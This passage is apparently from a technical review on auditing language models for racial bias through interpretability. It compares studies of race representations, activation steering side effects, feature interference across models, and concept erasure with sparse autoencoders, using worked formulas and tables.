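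These interventions are a weaker test than they look. The task was to print the name of a race, and the neurons are close to the output and promote those names. Suppressing the neurons for "Asian" makes the model less likely to print "Asian", and most of the remaining cases were White patients. The samples were also small, with Qwen's most common error appearing in only 27 sentences and Mistral's in only 16. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

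### The three studies compared

| | Mortgages | Healthcare | Race and ethnicity cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main models | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers | every second layer of 48; SAEs at four | one middle layer | the last four |
| Unit | average difference vector; SAE features | SAE features | MLP neurons |
| How race appears | names | clinical notes, sometimes stated | stated or hinted |
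| Causal test | adding the vector | amplifying and ablating features | forcing neurons negative |
| Effect | nearly all approvals by the White-named group reversed | large in simple tasks, very small in realistic ones | most errors corrected |
| One clear unit for race? | none found | yes | no, many partial ones |

The healthcare SAEs were about as wide as the mortgage SAEs, so a width of 16,000 can be enough for a race feature. This is only weak evidence that the mortgage SAEs were wide enough, because the models and texts differ. Patients' notes contain many correlates of race, whereas a mortgage application contains a name.

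Only the mortgage study examines race across layers, and its results don't fit a simple rise in entanglement with depth. The race vector affects decisions most in Gemma's middle layers and hardly at all near the end.

### Uses it, or could use it

Steering shows that a model could use an association. In the mortgage study, the effective push was up to 40 times the average difference in activations between a White-named and a Black-named applicant. No real application produces such activations, and a large enough push in many other directions might also cause denials. In the matched pairs, where the difference was its natural size, changing the name changed 22 decisions out of 1,500, some in each direction. With this prompt, Gemma can tell the names apart but hardly uses the difference in its decisions.

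Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The best instructions from each of four runs produced approval gaps of 27.6, 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points on new applicants. The instructions with the two largest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name. These results are better evidence of risk than steering, because a lender could write similar instructions without meaning to discriminate. Fine-tuning 5,888 of the model's weights also produced strong discrimination, but the researchers trained those weights to deny Black-named applicants. Training them to deny applicants with an arbitrary set of names might have worked as well.

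An experiment shows that a model uses an association only if removing the natural difference changes the model's ordinary output. The case histories in the healthcare study come close to this. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, provide a cleaner example because their models were already visibly biased. Gemma 2B accepted White-named university applicants about 15 percentage points more often than Black-named ones.

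They searched for a group of directions in the model's activations where swapping two applicants' values has the same effect as swapping their names. The swapped values come from real prompts, so the activations stay close to normal. After the swap, the model's decision matched its decision with the swapped name 74–85% of the time. Replacing every applicant's values in those directions with the average reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%, which means the model had been using those directions.

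In Gemma, the best-performing set contained 500 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space. This is another sign that race needn't be confined to one feature, although a set that large could include other information. Changing the format of the admissions prompt could make the method fail, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the prompt a lender or university uses.

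## Steering one concept and moving others

Tripathy and Buckmann recorded how steering on race changed mortgage decisions, but not whether it also changed how the model represented income or county. Checking for such side effects requires texts for which the values of several concepts are known.

### Four concepts with known answers

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), eleven values in all. They can keep the concepts independent or correlate two of them, for example by making most science sentences positive.

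They looked for these concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using linear probes and several types of SAE. One type, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on the difference between the activations for two sentences. Probes identified the concepts best unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most SAE features helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's performance usually levelled off at about ten features.

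By these measures the SAEs separate the concepts well, so Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in all eleven values. They calculated two scores:

selectivity = change in the steered value / total change in the values of other concepts

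independence = change in a value from steering its own feature / total change in it from steering the features of other concepts

This table gives the selectivity scores for SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts:

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, average | Pythia-70M, best value | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, best value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
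| Top-K | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. These changes are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical unintended change is about half as large as the intended one. If steering moved every value equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the lowest average selectivity shows some control. The scores probably overstate the mixing a little, because steering towards the past tense also steers away from the present, and both changes count in the total.

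Choosing features by their estimated effect on the probe gave larger changes but slightly lower selectivity. Training the SAEs on data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.9 produced much the same pattern of side effects. In sample texts from Mueller and colleagues, Gemma with its science feature amplified continued "Once upon a time," with a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. When the SAE was trained on data in which science sentences were always positive, the girl was also described as "brave".

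### Effects that add up and are still mixed

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects occur because features interact, so that steering one changes how the model responds to another. They steered two features separately, added the two resulting changes in a value, and compared the sum with the change from steering both together. The sums predicted the joint changes almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The researchers call such pairs disjoint and conclude that disjoint features can still be unselective.

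Suppose an SAE has a sentiment feature that writes along (1, 0) and a tense feature that writes along (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, but the later layers read sentiment along (0.8, 0.6) and tense along (0.6, 0.8).

| Feature steered by 1 | Change in sentiment | Change in tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Tense | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Both | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The effects add up exactly, and neither feature controls only one concept. Selective control depends on the angle between the direction a feature writes and the directions that later layers read. An SAE's training objective doesn't account for those later layers, and making its features perpendicular to one another doesn't help.

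The additivity test is also weaker than the word "disjoint" suggests. Two features that write in exactly the same direction would also pass it, as long as the model's response is roughly linear. The result is almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders because they work on the final layer, where the probe is a linear function of the activations, so no later computation could produce an interaction. It is more informative for the other SAEs, whose effects pass through half of the model's layers before they are measured.

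The study is a favourable setting for steering because it has only four simple concepts and clean labels. However, the scores in the table all come from a single, extreme steering strength, so an auditor who uses gentler interventions may see a different balance of intended and unintended effects.

### Unrelated features that overlap in more than one model

Voice, tense, sentiment and domain are all properties of a sentence, but Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for side effects between features with no apparent connection. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 features for every layer of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small.

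The researchers compared features by the cosine between their directions in the model, which they call interference, and by the cosine between text embeddings of their machine-written labels, which measures how related the features seem to a reader. They grouped features with similar labels into clusters and paired each target feature with features from other clusters at several levels of interference, so the features in a pair seemed unrelated by label even when their directions overlapped.

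They then intervened on the second feature of each pair and measured whether the model's next-token predictions moved towards the target. Each target has a set of tokens that activate it strongly. The score is

score = Σ (probability of token t) × (highest cosine between t and any token in the target's set), summing over the vocabulary

Suppose the target is a feature for cities, and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.1 and "the" 0.9. If their similarities to the target's tokens are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. If an intervention raises "Rome" to 0.2 and lowers "the" to 0.8, the score becomes 0.20, an increase of a third.

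In both models, intervening on the unrelated feature moved predictions towards the target, and the shift was larger for pairs with more interference, as the interference formula for superposition implies. It is more surprising that such pairs exist and recur. Two random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an overlap of 0.4 between unrelated features is very unlikely to be chance.

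Gong and colleagues also took interfering pairs that occur in both small models and tried the corresponding interventions on larger chat models. One version needs no access to the model's internals. They counted how often it lifted tokens of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows the advantage over a random intervention, in percentage points:

| Target type | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
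| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |

All but the smallest of these differences are statistically significant, so some transfer occurs. But the random interventions succeeded between 7% and 42% of the time, and the average advantage over them is only 2.5 points. For several other target types, the transfer was not noticeable. In the two small models themselves, the same test did worse than random interventions for numbers in GPT-2 small and for science in Pythia-70M. The abstract describes the transfer as reliable, which is too strong for this version of the test. A version that acts on the activations of the 8B and 9B models did much better, succeeding more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions after the researchers tuned its strength.

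Some neurons in the small models connect to more than 500 features. Switching these off changed predictions less than switching off neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them often changed predictions far more. Ablation alone would therefore make these neurons look unimportant.

### A cost of packing, or a record of meaning

Researchers disagree about why directions overlap. In the usual account of superposition, some overlap is unavoidable when a model stores so many features, and which ones overlap is mostly accidental. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, argue that much of the overlap is meaningful. People who call something "soft" also tend to call it "kind", and a model that has learned this may store the two ideas in similar directions because what it learns about one then applies to the other.

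Both accounts predict that steering along one direction moves another in proportion to their cosine. They differ about which directions have a large cosine:

| | Accident of packing | Record of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that overlap most | no pattern | pairs that people associate |
| Typical size of overlap | about 1/√width | often much larger |
| Separately trained models | different pairs overlap | the same pairs overlap |
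| Side effects of steering | small and scattered | concentrated on related concepts, in a predictable direction |
| Forcing directions to be perpendicular | cleans up the readings | damages the concepts |

Kozlowski and colleagues tested the second account using a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each of 28 scales, they computed a direction in Google's Gemma 3 models by averaging the differences between the embedding vectors of ten pairs of opposite words. They then projected the vectors of 301 rated words onto these directions. The correlations between the projections and the human ratings range from 0.3 to 0.7.

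They also tried whitening, which removes correlations between the axes of the space and had been proposed by other researchers to reduce side effects. It lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Making the directions more independent therefore removed some of their meaning, as the second account predicts, though most of the correlation remained.

This study covers only the embedding matrix. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) ran the test at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, with 360 words and 32 scales. The correlations with human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to just over 0.8. The cosine between two scales' directions also closely tracked the correlation between the survey ratings on those scales. The three main axes of variation among the 32 directions covered more than 45% of their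 variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all the directions were perpendicular.

The model had to choose which of two opposite words better suited a third word. The researchers shifted the third word's vector along the direction of a different scale and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In their example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call it "soft". Across pairs of scales, the size and sign of these spillovers followed the cosine between the two directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline found much smaller spillovers in the 70B model, but the intended effects were also weaker, which they interpret as resistance to steering in general. Dividing one by the other, as the selectivity score does, would show whether the larger model is any less selective.

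These directions may overlap partly because of how the researchers build them. Nearly every pair of opposites contrasts a word people like with one they dislike, so averaging ten such pairs for "beautiful–ugly" will leave some "good–bad" in the result. A supporter of the second account would answer that people also associate beauty with goodness, and the survey supports this.

The interfering pairs that Gong and colleagues found don't fit either account well. They recur in separately trained models and overlap far more than random directions do, which is evidence against their being accidental. But most of them look meaningless. Gong and colleagues had two language models examine 459,229 pairs with unrelated labels and interference above 0.4. At least one of the models found a plausible hidden connection for only 27.7% of the pairs, and most of those connections were still counterintuitive.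 One pair links places with data types in programming languages.

In a second check, a language model compared two pairs with equally unrelated labels, one with much more interference than the other, and had to choose the more related pair. It chose the one with more interference 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so interference and meaning are weakly linked. Gong and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect real regularities that people can't easily name. For example, a pair involving Beethoven and frustration, which both language models had rejected, might come from texts about his deafness.

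A more mundane explanation is that some machine-written labels are wrong, which can make two related features look unrelated. Another is that both small models learned from English web text with similar quirks, so an overlap they share could reflect a pattern in the data, such as web pages that mix code with addresses, rather than a connection in meaning. Comparing models trained on quite different texts would help separate these possibilities.

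A meaningful overlap can still be harmful. If an overlap between a religion and violence mirrors how people associate the two, it is the prejudice an auditor is looking for, yet it would count as a success for the model under the survey method. If the overlap were accidental, she might expect it to vanish in another model of the same kind. A few random directions give a fair baseline for side effects if overlaps are accidental, but if they are meaningful, she needs to compare the side effect with those on other concepts that people associate equally strongly with the steered one.

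### How much steering costs in practice

Two studies from the second half of 2026 measure side effects over a wider range of behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) first determines how strongly one can steer each behaviour before the text degrades, then records how 67 behaviours respond as the strength increases. The resulting table has one row per steered behaviour, with positive or negative entries for the other behaviours that changed. An auditor could build the same kind of table, with one row for each concept they intend to steer.

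*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven kinds of degradation into one score and compares it with how well the model expresses the steered concept. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, methods with an adjustable strength generally caused more side effects as they became more effective. No method that acts on activations did better overall than asking for the concept in the prompt. Gentle steering sometimes improved the other measures.

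### Separability, and how much of a unit to remove

Removing a concept, like adding one, may affect other concepts that share its units. But a shared unit might respond strongly to sport and weakly to business, so the strength of its activation can still distinguish the two. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept.

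Let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of one unit's activations for k concepts, and let M be their average. With H for entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits,

divergence = H(M) − average of H(f₁), …, H(f_k)

separability = √(divergence / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if the unit has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Suppose there are two concepts and activations are either low or high:

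| High on sport | High on business | Divergence | Separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the third row would count as polysemantic under any rule based only on whether it is ever highly active on both concepts. The square root makes weak separation look larger than it is, as the second row shows.

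Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this score over the units of Gemma-2-2B and of two SAEs for it, using five datasets. By this score, the SAEs separated the concepts better on every dataset. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with 65,000. On emotions, the gain was much smaller, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45. Some of the gain could come from rarely active units, which are common in SAEs. A unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, and a rarely active unit could meet that condition because it is active on so few examples. Repeating the calculation with shuffled concept labels would show how much of the gain comes from rarity.

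The score also needs concept labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) calls this the main limitation of such measures and proposes a measure that doesn't need them. The labels are less of a problem for an auditor who starts from named concepts.

### Full masking and partial suppression

The researchers then tried to erase one concept while leaving the others intact. Full masking sets the units that are most active on the concept to zero. Partial suppression reduces an activation only as far as it seems to belong to the concept. Their own version of it works as follows, with p for the probability that an activation came from the target concept:

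new activation = (1 − p) × old activation

p = density of this activation under the target concept / sum of its densities under all concepts

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on some text, and values near 3 are three times as common for sport as for business and don't occur for other topics. When the method erases sport, p is 0.75 and the activation falls to 0.75. If the activation is instead 2, and values near 2 are three times as common for business as for sport, p is 0.25 and the activation falls only to 1.5. Full masking would set both to zero. The method doesn't change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average, because the estimates there are unreliable.

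The table compares the two methods on Gemma-2-2B, using the SAE with 65,000 features and an average of 93 active at once. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Task | Units | Method | Loss on the erased concept | Average loss on the others | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | neurons | full | 71 | 59 | 22.9 |
| Parts of speech | SAE features | full | 68 | 68 | 1.7 |
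| Parts of speech | neurons | partial | 28 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Parts of speech | SAE features | partial | 58 | 28 | 0.3 |
| News topics | neurons | full | 28 | 19 | 16.9 |
| News topics | SAE features | full | 67 | 7 | 4.8 |
| News topics | neurons | partial | 36 | 1 | 0.4 |
| News topics | SAE features | partial | 62 | 2 | 0.2 |

Fereidouni and colleagues measure an intervention's precision by how much more it reduces the model's accuracy and confidence on the erased concept than on the other concepts. By this measure, their partial method worked better on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while full masking worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40. They conclude that SAEs allow more precise control, provided that the intervention uses the distributions.

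Subtracting the damage to other concepts from the damage to the target favours strong interventions, though. For parts of speech, partially suppressing SAE features removes 30 points more from the target than from the others, compared with 22 points for neurons. But it also damages the other concepts more than five times as much as suppressing neurons does. The target loses about twice as much as the others with SAE features, and over five times as much with neurons. A fair comparison would adjust the strength until both interventions remove the same amount of the target, then compare the damage to other concepts. In the second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, partial suppression raised perplexity far more with SAE features than with neurons (by 4.2 compared with 0.2 on news topics).

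Across models and datasets, separability correlates with the precision of erasure (0.77 for partial methods and 0.66 for full masking). Mueller and colleagues found that measures of separateness don't predict selective steering, but the two results may be compatible. The erasure study intervenes just before the output head, so no later layer can spread the change to other concepts. Its correlation also pools neurons, which score low on both separability and precision, with SAE features, which score high on both, so it may reflect little more than the difference between the two kinds of unit. Calculating the correlation for SAE features alone would better test whether separability predicts precision.

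### The layers these studies steered

None of these studies gives a curve of side effects against depth. Most of them use a single layer in each model:

| Study | Where it intervened |
| --- | --- |
| Mueller and colleagues | layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70M and 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B; the final layer for sparse shift autoencoders |
| Gong and colleagues | features from every layer of two small models, grouped by overlap and not by depth |
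| Kozlowski and colleagues | token embeddings, before the first layer |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | 30% of the way through the 3B model and 50% through the 70B model |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | after the final layer, just before the output head |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28 in three models |
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | layer 20 in both Gemma 2 models |

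Several of these choices favour the layers where steering works. The forecasting study found the range of layers where steering reliably changes the target, then used one near its centre. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose their layers after preliminary tests of where the semantic structure was clear. Layer 20 is three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B but about halfway through Gemma-2-9B, so using the same layer number in two models doesn't hold relative depth fixed.

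Gong and colleagues, who come closest to discussing depth, found that interventions on SAE features had much less effect in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M, which has half as many layers. Extra layers might dampen a change made in the middle of the model, but they conclude that the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B is deeper than both and its effect on their main measure fell between theirs. Mueller and colleagues report that in pilot experiments, the other types of SAE tended to separate and steer concepts worse when trained on the final layer than on the middle one. This would fit a rise in entanglement towards the output, but they give no figures for it.

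Comparing pushes at different layers would not be enough to show whether concepts become more entangled with depth, because the choice of layer also determines how many later layers can spread the push to other concepts. A push at layer 5 passes through many later layers, while a push at the last layer reaches only the output head, so side effects could shrink with depth even if entanglement grew. To separate the two effects, researchers could measure the change with probes a fixed number of layers after each intervention, say three. They would also need SAEs of equal width at every layer and a push of the same size relative to the activations, as in the study of the piano. If selectivity still fell from early layers to late ones, the concepts themselves would be harder to steer separately in later layers.
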